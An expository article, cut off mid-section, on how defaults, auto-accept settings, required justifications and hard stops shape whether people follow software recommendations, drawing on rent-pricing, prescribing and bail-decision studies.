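# Auto-accept defaults and override friction in decision-support software

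## How a software recommendation becomes a decision

Decision-support software recommends an action that a person is formally free to accept or refuse. Landlords use it to set rents, hospitals to check prescriptions, and programmers to write and run code. How much the user decides in practice depends on details that look minor, such as which option the screen preselects, whether a refusal needs a reason, and what happens when nobody answers.

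An invented example introduces most of the terms. A property manager looks after a building of 200 flats. Each morning a screen shows her yesterday's rent for a vacant two-bedroom flat, $2,000 a month, and the software's recommended rent for today, $2,060. She can accept the new figure, keep yesterday's, or type in another. She is the operator, the person who receives the recommendation and may accept, change or refuse it. An override is any decision to do something other than what the software recommended, so she overrides it if she types $2,030 and also if she keeps $2,000. The default is what happens if she makes no choice. In the simplest version of the product, the default is yesterday's rent.

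Her employer can make refusing a recommendation easier or harder. Accepting takes one click. Refusing may open a box in which she must record a reason before she can go on, a rule known as required justification. It may also trigger escalation, which passes her disagreement with the software to a superior or an adviser. If she enters $1,800, she may face a hard stop, a screen that blocks her until she raises the figure or obtains an exception. Override friction is the extra time, effort, explanation or personal risk involved in refusing a recommendation rather than accepting it. A box that takes ten seconds to fill in adds five minutes to every morning if she refuses thirty recommendations, and a supervisor who brings up overrides at the annual review can add more friction than any box does.

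Her employer can also turn on auto-accept, which applies recommendations without review when they fall within set limits, for example when the new rent is within 5 percent of yesterday's.

### Four ways to share the decision

Products differ in how much the software does before the operator responds. It can only advise, showing $2,060 on the screen and leaving the manager to enter any new rent herself in the publishing system. It can act on consent, publishing the new rent once she clicks "accept". It can act unless vetoed, displaying $2,060 at 8 a.m. and publishing it at noon if she has not objected. Or it can act and report, publishing the rent immediately and adding a line to a log.

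| Arrangement | Level on the 1978 scale | Rent if the manager does nothing | What keeping $2,000 takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise and wait | 2 to 4 | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Act on consent | 5 | $2,000 | Nothing |
| Act unless vetoed | 6 | $2,060 from noon | An objection before noon |
| Act and report | 7 to 9 | $2,060 at once | Noticing the change and reversing it |

The levels in the table come from a ten-level scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of alternatives, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it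 acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only on request, and at level 9 only if the computer "decides to". At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. Levels 1 and 10 fall outside decision support, because the computer recommends nothing at level 1 and nobody can refuse its recommendation at level 10.

Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains that the scale answered the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and that its inventors never meant it as a guide to design. Designers and researchers used it widely anyway. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) still sorts data-analysis programs by the scale's ten levels, and finds only five levels in use.

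### One setting

Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses the default. Suppose the property manager's product applies changes only with her consent, and then someone at head office ticks a box marked "apply changes within 5 percent at noon unless the manager objects". The forecasts, the screen, the buttons and her job description stay the same. But if she doesn't respond to a recommended change from $2,000 to $2,060, the figure now becomes $2,060 instead of staying at $2,000.

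The limits on auto-accept need close reading, because a 5 percent limit measured from the previous day's rent doesn't cap the total increase. If the software recommends a 1 percent rise each day while the manager takes a week off, a $2,000 rent will be about $2,144 when she returns, 7 percent higher, although each daily rise was well below the limit. Auto-accept can also publish recommendations immediately instead of waiting for the noon deadline, in which case the software changes the rent first and reports it afterward.

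How useful a veto is depends on the time allowed for it. Level 6 is usually summarized as giving the human a "restricted time to veto". *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reproduces a more generous wording from the longer original table, in which the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The paper also points out that the table lists functions such as approving and starting an action but none for stopping one, even though level 6 makes sense only if somebody is watching and can stop the action. Four hours is plenty of time for a manager at her desk to check one flat, but not much for two hundred, and a manager on leave has no chance to use the veto.

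A product's name or sales description is therefore a poor guide to which arrangement its users work under. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, repeats an example from earlier work on the scale, a photocopier that can leave sorting and stapling to the user, only sort the pages, or both sort and staple. Its level of automation depends on the mode someone picks. The person who picks the photocopier's mode is also the one who uses it, but the property manager may have no access to the setting that determines what happens when she doesn't respond.

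Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related objection to the scale. He calls it "mind-limiting" because its single dimension makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts automation and control on separate axes and argues that a system can be high on both. Auto-accept can illustrate this. A manager who sets the 5 percent limit herself, gets a message about each change and can undo it with a click has a good deal of both. If head office sets the same limit and locks it with a password, she has only the automation.

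The scale has a second restriction, which its inventors stated but later users tended to drop. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original title confined it to "a single elemental decisive step". Setting a rent takes several steps, because someone or something has to collect data on competing buildings, forecast demand, choose a figure and publish it. Inagaki describes a refinement made by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, which gives separate levels to acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A rent product can do the first two entirely by itself and only advise on the third. Its operator can then choose any figure but has no independent view of the market to base that choice on.

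### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the right to decide, while effective authority belongs to whoever's choice usually takes effect. The property manager has formal authority over the rent in every version of the product that lets her refuse a recommendation, and the levels of the scale describe little more than this formal authority.

Economists drew the distinction for human organisations well before anyone applied it to software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use "real authority" to mean effective control over decisions, and argue that it comes from information. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and both probabilities rise with effort. If the superior succeeds, she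 picks the project she likes best. Otherwise, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because choosing blindly could turn out worse and the two want at least partly the same things. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The probability that the subordinate's proposal goes through because the superior is uninformed is therefore (1 − *E*)*e*.

The property manager corresponds to the superior in this model, and the software to the subordinate. If she works out the right rent for herself one time in ten, and the software has a usable answer nine times in ten, then its figure goes through unexamined in 81 percent of cases. She makes an informed choice of her own in 10 percent, and in the remaining 9 percent the rent does not change. This happens even though she keeps the right to decide and, like the superior in the model, can overrule her subordinate without penalty.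 Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority downwards, and a manager with two hundred flats and a noon deadline faces both.

The analogy is imperfect because the subordinate in the model has private interests, such as an easier job or a better career, and software has none. But the company that built the software and the employer that configured it do have interests, and on that basis Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the argument to commercial AI systems. Park is concerned about the shift from forecasts, which inform a manager's judgment, to language model output, which is typically a proposed action with a plausible rationale. A busy manager who signs such proposals has in effect delegated the judgment. Park concludes that a system can acquire real authority by setting the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers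 keep the formal sign-off. Johnson and colleagues had made a similar point against the ten levels. Fetching options ranks below selecting one, but if the fetcher filters the list and the selector has no other way to learn what exists, it is unclear which of them holds the power.

In one aviation case, the machine has effective authority, as its designers intend. Airliners carry a system that warns of an impending mid-air collision and issues an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb". According to Inagaki, the system cannot move the aircraft, and pilots may disregard the instruction if they are sure it is wrong, so it counts as level 4, a mere suggestion. But pilots are also supposed to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, which leaves so little time for doubt that they will usually follow the instruction.

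*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) proposes a test of whether formal authority is real in scientific work shared between people and AI, and the test transfers easily to decision-support software. Approval has substance only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate. Otherwise the checkpoint risks becoming "ceremonial", and the person who signs may have to answer for results she could not control. The test treats escalation as a power the operator needs, since it lets her take a doubtful recommendation to a superior when she chooses. In the rent example, escalation is a burden because every refusal goes to a superior automatically, which gives the manager a reason to accept.

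### Reading an acceptance rate

The usual measure of effective authority is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that operators follow. The rate depends on how closely the outcome must match the recommendation and on whether recommendations the operator never saw are counted. Suppose a manager's software recommends 100 rents one morning. The published rent matches the recommendation exactly in 70 cases, differs by less than 1 percent in 20, and differs by more in 10. The acceptance rate is 70 percent if only exact matches count and 90 percent if differences under 1 percent also count. If 40 of the exact matches were auto-accepted without the manager seeing them, she accepted 30 of the 60 recommendations she did see without changing them, a rate of 50 percent. All three rates are correct, so a party to a dispute can choose which one to cite.

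Even after we agree on how to count acceptances, a high acceptance rate has at least three possible causes. Suppose the manager overrides 5 of 100 recommendations. She may have checked all 100 against her own knowledge of the building and found 95 of them sound, in which case the advice is good. She may have checked only 10, disagreed with 5 of those, and accepted the other 90 without checking them. Or she may have checked all 100 and disagreed with 50, but accepted 45 of those because she didn't think overriding them was worth filling in the justification box and answering her supervisor's questions.

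The acceptance rate cannot distinguish these cases. Suppose a manager checks a share *c* of recommendations, disagrees with a share *d* of those she checks, and overrides a share *f* of those she disagrees with. If she accepts everything she does not check, her acceptance rate is 1 − *cdf*. That rate is 95 percent for the careful manager with good software (*c* = 1, *d* = 0.05, *f* = 1), the one who barely looks (*c* = 0.1, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 1), and the one who gives up (*c* = 1, *d* = 0.5, *f* = 0.1).

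A low *c* often points to automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which the operator follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which she misses a problem because the software did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes discounting contradictory information in its definition, so the bias can also lower *d*, as when the manager looks at the evidence against the recommended rent and dismisses it. But failing to check is not always a bias. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior approves proposals she has not examined because that is her best policy given the time she has.

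Low acceptance rates are ambiguous too. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it outperforms human judgment. A manager prone to it may override half of the software's recommendations and set worse rents than the software would have.

Telling the causes apart requires observing *c*, *d* and *f* separately. An experimenter can plant wrong recommendations and count how many people catch them, or remove the justification box and see whether overrides rise. Records from working systems seldom separate the causes so clearly, but they may show how long operators spent on each screen, what reasons they gave, and how their superiors responded to overrides. The following sections cover such evidence from experiments, from hospital and court records, and, in most detail, from the case of RealPage, a US company that settled a federal lawsuit over its rent-pricing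 software without admitting wrongdoing.

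## Theory of defaults and the cost of refusing

A property manager who disagrees with a recommendation and accepts it anyway may be acting quite sensibly. Let *b* be what she expects to gain by overriding, *t* the cost of the extra time, *q* the chance that her refusal goes to a supervisor, and *k* what that costs her personally, perhaps an awkward conversation or a worse review. She overrides only if

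*b* > *t* + *q*·*k*

The right-hand side is a threshold. Any disagreement worth less to her than the threshold ends up in the records as an acceptance.

In an invented example, the manager examines 100 recommendations and disagrees with 60 of them, and her expected gains from overriding are spread evenly between $0 and $20. If refusing costs nothing, she overrides all 60 and her acceptance rate is 40 percent. Her employer then adds a justification box that takes $1.50 of her time, and a rule that sends 30 percent of refusals to her supervisor, at a personal cost to her of $20 each. She now overrides only when she expects to gain more than $1.50 + 0.3 × $20 = $7.50. On average, she accepts 22.5 of the 60 recommendations she disagrees with (37.5 percent), which raises her acceptance rate to 62.5 percent even though neither the recommendations nor her opinion of them has changed.

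Most of the rise comes from the prospect of escalation to the supervisor, which stops 18 overrides beyond the 4.5 that the box alone would stop. Yet only about 11 refusals reach the supervisor, who might conclude that the rule hardly affects anyone. If the employer escalated 92.5 percent of refusals, the threshold would reach $20, the manager would never refuse, and the supervisor would have no cases. A short list of escalations can therefore mean either that operators agree with the software or that they have stopped objecting.

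Economists estimate thresholds of this kind from behaviour. *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics* (Choukhmane, 2025) fits a model of lifetime saving to the choices of workers whose employers automatically enrol them in a pension. The model needs a switching cost of about $250 to match the data. This estimate combines everything that keeps people from switching, so it shows how large the threshold is but not what it consists of.

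The threshold can also change over time. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) treats overrides as a limited stock, so the threshold depends on how many remain and how much time is left. A manager who thinks her supervisor will tolerate ten refusals a month has one fewer for later each time she refuses, so she may object to a rent on the 2nd and accept a similar one on the 20th. The paper finds that overrides in records from homeless services shifted with openings in capacity and clustered early in the calendar.

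### The cost of noticing

With auto-accept, the manager also has to find and read each change before she knows whether she disagrees. If this takes *n* units of effort per change, she spends *n* on all 100 changes to find the 60 she dislikes.

In the invented case, with no override friction, a look is worth $6.00 to her on average, because she has a 60 percent chance of finding a disagreement worth $10. With the $7.50 threshold, only 37.5 percent of looks lead to an override, and each override leaves her $6.25 better off after its costs, so a look is worth only $2.34. Suppose noticing a change costs her $3.

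| | No override friction | $7.50 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Software waits for her consent | 40% accepted | 62.5% accepted |
| Auto-accept, $3 to notice each change | 40% accepted | 100% accepted |

Auto-accept alone makes no difference here, because she still finds it worthwhile to look, but combined with the threshold it makes her stop looking altogether. The change is abrupt because the example assumes all changes look alike to her until she reads them. A real manager would probably check the large ones and skip the rest.

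The same reasoning applies when a recommendation is visible but takes work to judge. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models a person who either accepts an AI system's answer or solves the problem herself at an effort cost λ. She gets a reward γ if the answer is right and a penalty β if it is wrong. She accepts if the system's chance of being right is at least her own chance minus λ/(γ + β). If the reward and the penalty are $10 each and the effort costs $2, she will accept an answer up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. For example, she will accept one with an 80 percent chance of being right even if her own would have an 88 percent chance.

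These calculations assume that she decides not to look, but people may not think of looking. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, separate switching costs from inattention and from beliefs about quality. In their field experiment, they changed the default for Google users to Bing, and many of those users did not switch back, which they interpret as a sign of inattention. A shorter form does not help an inattentive operator, but a message about each change might.

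### Why defaults stick

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, distinguish three explanations of why people keep a default: effort, implied endorsement and reference dependence.

Effort includes both acting and deciding what one wants, and people can give it more weight than the time it takes would suggest. Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, studied employees' savings accounts in Afghanistan and attributed the default effect largely to the mental effort of thinking through the options and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate burdens and benefits. The property manager fills in the justification box now, while the better rent and the supervisor's reaction come later. If she counts everything later at half its value, the box weighs twice as much against the gain, and her threshold rises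 from $7.50 to $9.00. Dinner and colleagues doubt that people who keep a default are spending their effort optimally, because default effects are large in retirement saving, where a great deal of money is at stake. Choukhmane's estimate of $250, lower than previous ones, makes effort a more plausible explanation, although it is still a high cost for filling in a form.

Implied endorsement means that people take the default as advice from whoever chose it. The meta-analysis *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* finds that defaults are more effective when they work this way. Decision-support software already gives explicit advice, but its settings can imply more. If head office sets the software to apply changes under 5 percent automatically, the manager may infer that head office thinks those changes need no checking.

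Reference dependence means people judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to the default, almost as if they had already chosen the default. Dinner and colleagues attribute this to the order in which people think of reasons. Someone who starts with the default first recalls arguments for it, which makes arguments for the alternative harder to recall. A manager who finds $2,060 already in place may think first of the expensive building next door, and only later, if at all, of the broken lift.

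Their first experiment compared effort, endorsement and reference dependence as explanations for default effects. Participants imagined that a contractor had fitted their home with one of two types of light bulb and would swap it for the other at no charge. Of the 190 participants whose answers the researchers kept, 44 percent chose the incandescent bulb when it was already installed, compared with 20 percent when the efficient bulb was. Participants' ratings of effort and endorsement did not predict who kept the default. The balance of the reasons they listed did statistically account for the default's effect. This is good evidence that a default can work through reference dependence, but weak evidence against effort as an explanation, because the imagined swap required almost no effort.

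Effort, endorsement and the reference point can also favor different options. When rent software waits for consent, effort and the reference point favor the default, yesterday's $2,000, while the software's endorsement favors $2,060. Under auto-accept, all three favor $2,060.

### Who takes the blame

The *q*·*k* term counts against refusing even if the manager turns out to be right. She is blamed only when something goes wrong. If she sets her own rent and the flat stands empty, the vacancy is her fault, but if it stands empty at the recommended rent, she can say that she followed the software.

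Suppose, again with invented figures, that a bad outcome costs her $50 in blame if she refused the advice and $10 if she accepted it. Refusing would go wrong one time in ten and accepting four times in ten. Her expected blame is $5 if she refuses and $4 if she accepts, so accepting is safer for her even though it is four times as likely to go wrong.

Refusing a default also looks more deliberate than accepting it. Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, in *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences*, start from the finding that people often attribute stronger preferences to someone who switches away from a default than to someone who passively accepts it. A refusal that works out may also earn no credit, because nobody sees the problem it prevented, such as a vacancy.

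*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) applies the idea to judges who decide whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. A judge looks mistaken if a defendant released without posting money is arrested again, but can't be proved wrong for requiring money and so keeping the defendant in jail. Under Albright's liability theory, a recommendation to be lenient makes leniency less risky for the judge because whoever designed the recommendation shares the blame.

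In June 2011, a new Kentucky law added a recommendation that judges not require money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could already see each defendant's predicted risk, so the law should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only as information. If recommendations give judges cover, lenient decisions should have become more common for those defendants. Albright estimates that they did, by 30 to 40 percent in cases near the cut-off between moderate and high risk. The time it took to refuse can explain little of this increase, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to an official on the phone. Endorsement remains a possible explanation, because judges may have read the law as a statement of what the state wanted.

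Elections provide a second test because a visible mistake does a judge more harm at election time. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, find that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election become much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and that they return to normal shortly afterwards. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, but so would a wish to look tough on crime, which would push judges towards detention even without an algorithm.

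Employers can change how they assign blame. If the property manager's bosses also charged her $50 for accepting a recommendation that failed, her expected blame would be $5 for refusing and $20 for accepting, so she would refuse.

### Recommendations that change preferences

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, combine information and blame in a single model. A judge chooses between jailing the defendant, which is the safe action, and releasing them, which is the risky one. The loss is *c*₁ if the judge jails someone who would have behaved well, and *c*₂ if the judge releases someone who then offends or fails to appear in court. To minimize expected loss, the judge should release anyone whose probability of misconduct is at most *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If *c*₂ is three times *c*₁, the cut-off is 25 percent.

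A recommendation to jail should raise the judge's estimate of the risk, since the algorithm uses data that she lacks. It also adds a personal loss, Δ, if she releases the defendant against the recommendation and the case goes badly. This loss lowers the cut-off to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ). If Δ makes the second error nine times as bad as the first, instead of three times, the cut-off falls from 25 percent to 10 percent. A judge who puts the risk at 20 percent, after taking the recommendation into account, now jails a defendant whom she would have released without Δ.

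The extra loss may come from audits, lawsuits or public criticism. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive it from loss aversion, with the recommended action as the reference point. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, Δ equals *c*₂ and the cut-off is about 14 percent, even without paperwork or a supervisor to answer to. The model allows a similar penalty for jailing someone against a recommendation to release, but McLaughlin and Spiess expect it to be smaller in practice because nobody learns how the jailed person would have behaved.

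As Δ grows, the judge follows the recommendation more often and her decisions get worse by the designer's own standard, because they reflect less of what she alone knows. The harm tends to be greatest in uncertain cases. In some settings, any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the algorithm should make no recommendation in uncertain cases. If withholding a recommendation carries no penalty, a suitable "don't know" option allows the judge and algorithm together to do at least as well as either would alone.

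The penalty in this model applies only to mistakes, so a judge who is certain that the advice is wrong loses nothing by refusing it. The *t* + *q*·*k* threshold, by contrast, applies to every refusal. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed penalty for every refusal as an extension, and point out that it may lead a person to follow a recommendation she knows is wrong. They find such a penalty less realistic for the medical and legal cases they have in mind, but think it fits a designer who penalizes every deviation, as an employer with a mandatory justification box does.

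### When friction helps

The economist Richard Thaler called burdens of this kind "sludge". Sunstein (2019), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, defines it as the friction that people face when they want to go in one direction or another, and says it can do good. Other definitions cover only harmful cases. Sunstein's *Sludge Audits* (2020) refers to "excessive or unjustified frictions", and Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, proposes extending the term beyond friction to any technique that leaves people worse off by their own standards. Override friction is sludge in Sunstein's 2019 sense, but whether it meets the harm-based definitions depends on which overrides it prevents.

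Several of Sunstein's defences of paperwork also apply to override friction. A justification box can interrupt a rash decision and collect reasons that show developers where their software fails. It can also filter out people who don't care enough to fill it in, but Sunstein calls this a crude way to select people because it also turns away those who are short of time. In *Optimal Sludge?*, Sunstein and Gosset (2020) describe this trade-off for public benefits, where paperwork screens out eligible people as well as ineligible ones, much as override friction stops good overrides as well as bad ones.

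Under the threshold model, friction improves decisions if the overrides it suppresses would, on average, have been worse than the advice. For a net benefit, that improvement must also be worth more than the time operators spend on the overrides they still make. In the invented case, the manager still makes 37.5 overrides, each taking $1.50 of time, for a total of $56.25, and friction suppresses 22.5. Leaving aside the supervisor's time, the employer gains only if those 22.5 overrides would have cost it more than $2.50 each on average. The manager expected each of them to be a gain, so friction can benefit the employer only if she is wrong about them or wants something different from her employer.

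Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, find that 90 percent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Override friction could improve many of these judges' decisions, but a uniform rule would also hinder the other 10 percent. The result doesn't contradict McLaughlin and Spiess, because the judge in their model interprets all her information correctly and differs from the designer only in her fear of blame. They acknowledge that following the advice more often may help if the judge and designer disagree about how serious each error is.

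Friction does harm when the operator has information the software lacks, such as that the lift has been out of order for a week. It is a poor filter for such knowledge because whether an operator overrides depends on how much she thinks is at stake and how little she fears her supervisor. A well-informed but junior manager may give up on an override that an overconfident one would easily complete. Whether friction does harm also depends on whose costs are counted. An override that keeps a rent low may cost the landlord money and save the tenant the same amount, not counting any effect on market rents when competing landlords use the same software.

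### Predictions

All of these explanations predict that defaults and friction raise acceptance, so a rise alone is not enough to distinguish them. They make different predictions about what would strengthen or weaken the effect.

| Explanation | Acceptance should rise when | Acceptance should fall when |
|---|---|---|
| Time and effort | Forms get longer or the operator gets busier | Accepting takes as long as refusing |
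| Inattention | The software acts first and reports later | A message announces each change |
| Endorsement | The operator trusts whoever chose the default | The operator learns that the default is arbitrary |
| Reference point | The recommended figure is already in place | The operator first lists reasons for the alternative |
| Blame | Mistakes are visible and scrutiny is high | Supervisors question acceptances as closely as refusals |

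Another test is to ask operators in private what they would have chosen. If they accepted the recommendation because they took the default as an endorsement, their own opinion should have moved towards it. If they accepted it to save time or avoid blame, they should still disagree with it. Planted errors can then help separate time from blame. An operator who is sure that a recommendation is wrong has little reason to fear blame for a bad outcome if she overrides it, but she still has to fill in the form. If she lets a small and obvious error through, the fixed time needed to refuse is the more likely cause.

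Anonymous volunteers in a laboratory have no supervisor and no annual review, so *q*·*k* is close to zero. In the invented case, removing this term would lower the threshold to $1.50 and the acceptance rate from 62.5 percent to 44.5 percent. A laboratory experiment could therefore find that a justification box barely matters, even if the same box stops far more overrides in an office where a supervisor reads the answers.

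## Experiments on defaults, required reasons and hard stops

Researchers have tested defaults far more often than they have tested the effort of refusing them. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* pools 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, from studies in which one group got an option unless they opted out and another got it only if they opted in. Making the option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In the 38 sets of results that recorded a yes-or-no choice, uptake was about 27 percentage points higher on average when the option was the default.

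That figure measures the effect of reversing a default. The meta-analysis left out studies that compared a default with a forced choice, in which people must pick something before continuing. The result therefore applies to the box at head office that switches a rent product from keeping yesterday's figure to publishing the new one, and less to adding a default to a screen that had none.

Individual results vary widely around the average. Forty-six of the 58 showed a significant increase in uptake, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a decrease. The I² statistic, which estimates the share of variation between results that isn't due to chance, was 98 percent. Unpublished failures probably don't explain the high average. A standard correction suggests that any missing studies found larger effects, and that including them would raise the estimate to 0.80. The paper advises caution,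 though, because such corrections are unreliable when results differ this much.

To explain the spread, the researchers had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would convey endorsement, make the default feel like the status quo, and make it easier to keep than to change. Endorsement was rated from 0 to 2, and each extra point was associated with an effect 0.32 standard deviations larger. Defaults that felt like the status quo had effects 0.31 standard deviations larger than those that did not. Defaults also had larger effects on consumer purchases and, less certainly, smaller effects on environmental choices. With all these factors in the analysis, I² was still 92 percent. A company that preselects an option can expect uptake to rise, but it has little basis for predicting by how much.

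The ease of opting out made no detectable difference in the meta-analysis, but it hardly varied across the studies, where opting out usually took only a tick. The paper contrasts them with Chile, where people who did not want to be organ donors could once tick a box when renewing their identity cards and later had to supply a notarized statement. The meta-analysis can't show the effect of a greater obstacle, such as having to visit a notary, so it doesn't rule out an effect of override friction.

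Some of the unexplained spread may come from how long people had to decide. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, in which defaults favoring the desired behavior had a larger advantage when people had less time to decide. With more time, the advantage was trivial or absent. If this carries over to work, the same auto-accept setting could have little effect on the rents a property manager sets in a quiet week but determine most of them in a busy one.

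### Written reasons for antibiotics

Ordering software can influence doctors' choices through the options it fills in or lists, such as a generic drug or a standard number of tablets, and through what it requires before accepting an order. One American research group tried both approaches on antibiotics for acute respiratory infections, which doctors often prescribe against guidelines.

*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the group's pilot trial, describes the gentler version, which left antibiotics as easy to order as before. When a clinician entered a diagnosis of respiratory infection, the software displayed ready-made orders for other treatments and leaflets to print for the patient. The researchers expected clinicians to infer that these alternatives deserved consideration, which is again the endorsement explanation.

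The more demanding version, which the group called accountable justification, added override friction. Clinicians who ordered an antibiotic saw an alert with the prescribing guidelines and a prompt to write down a reason. The group also tested a third measure outside the ordering software, a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the lowest rates among their colleagues.

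*The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a systematic review, reports the results of the pilot and of the larger trial that followed, which Meeker and colleagues published in 2016. The pilot found no significant reduction. Its odds ratio was 0.98 (confidence interval 0.42 to 2.29), so the true effect could have been anything from a large fall in prescribing to a large rise. In the larger trial, inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more with accountable justification than in the comparison group (confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1). The trial needed a comparison group because prescribing can fall during a trial for reasons unrelated to the prompt.

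The researchers then removed the prompts and checked again a year later. According to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*, inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1 to 10.2 percent among clinicians who had been writing justifications, while in the control clinics it fell from about 14 to 12 percent. The gap between the two groups shrank from about 8 points to about 2. Writing justifications for more than a year had evidently not taught most of these clinicians a lasting habit. Among clinicians who had received the monthly comparisons, the rate rose less, from 4.8 to 6.3 percent, and remained almost 6 points below that of the controls.

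This pattern is more consistent with the box raising the threshold for prescribing than with prescribers learning from it. While the box was there, they had to decide whether an antibiotic was worth writing a sentence to justify, and most of the effect disappeared when the box was removed. The prompt may also have reminded them of the guidelines, an effect that would fade in the same way.

The trial's main measure was also unusually favorable to friction. It counted prescriptions that guidelines advise against, so nearly every order the prompt deterred was an avoided error. The measure didn't cover antibiotics that patients needed.

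### A hard stop between two drugs

Taking the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole makes bleeding much more likely. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania used to phone clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians prescribed the combination anyway. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a trial they and their colleagues ran at two of the university's hospitals. They randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians, nearly all resident physicians, to either the usual phone call or a nearly hard stop.

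The stop blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get around it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering one particular reason, preventing a type of pneumonia. They entered that reason only seven times.

The researchers counted an alert as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians facing the hard stop met this standard after 111 of 194 alerts, or 57 percent. Clinicians in the control group met it for 20 of the 148 orders that would have triggered an alert, or 13.5 percent. Strom and Schinnar describe clinicians in the hard-stop group as 88 percent less likely to reorder, but that figure is a reduction in odds. Clinicians reordered the drug in 43 percent of cases with the hard stop and 86.5 percent without it, so the hard stop still cut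 the reorder rate by about half.

The university's ethics board had expected as much. Before the trial it was so confident in the alert that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical, and it approved the study only with monthly monitoring. About six months in, the same board stopped the trial early because of what the monitoring had turned up in four patients who faced delays or omissions in treatment:

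- One patient waited three days for the antibiotic.
- A critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment.
- Two patients went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three.

The patients' records showed no infection or clot that these delays could have caused. But four is not a small number here, because the 194 alerts involved only 52 patients.

The wording of the alert may have contributed. It offered an exception to clinicians who urgently needed to order the antibiotic. When clinicians tried to order warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, the message was only to discontinue the antibiotic first, with no instructions for patients who needed both drugs.

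The ten-minute measure would not have revealed any of this, because it counted a dropped order as a success whether the order was dangerous or the patient needed the drug. If clinicians facing the hard stop had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 of the 194, so the stop accounts for roughly 85 additional successes. Some of those probably prevented bleeds, and some delayed treatment. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms, since nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs.

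Comparing this trial with the antibiotic trial shows why the size of an effect on behaviour is a poor guide to its value. Both interventions made it harder to override a recommendation not to prescribe. In the antibiotic trial, the researchers measured only orders that were very likely to be mistakes. The hard stop applied to a combination that was usually a mistake but sometimes necessary, and having to phone the pharmacy deterred both mistaken and necessary orders. A tired resident may put off the call even when the patient needs the drug.

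*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, finds that almost all reported better prescribing, and that most of those that examined patients' health also reported a benefit there. It identifies the hard-stop trial as an exception, along with a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. In both cases, the software discouraged a treatment that some patients needed.

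### When rejecting an answer means correcting it

In many AI tools, users can accept an answer with a click but must work out a better one to reject it. No one intended this friction as a safeguard. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) isolated this extra work in a randomized experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States.

Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually written the figures themselves to control the errors. Participants judged whether each figure was correct. Half of them only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. The first three tables served a separate test of first impressions, so the researchers scored only the last seven, in which four figures were wrong and three were right.

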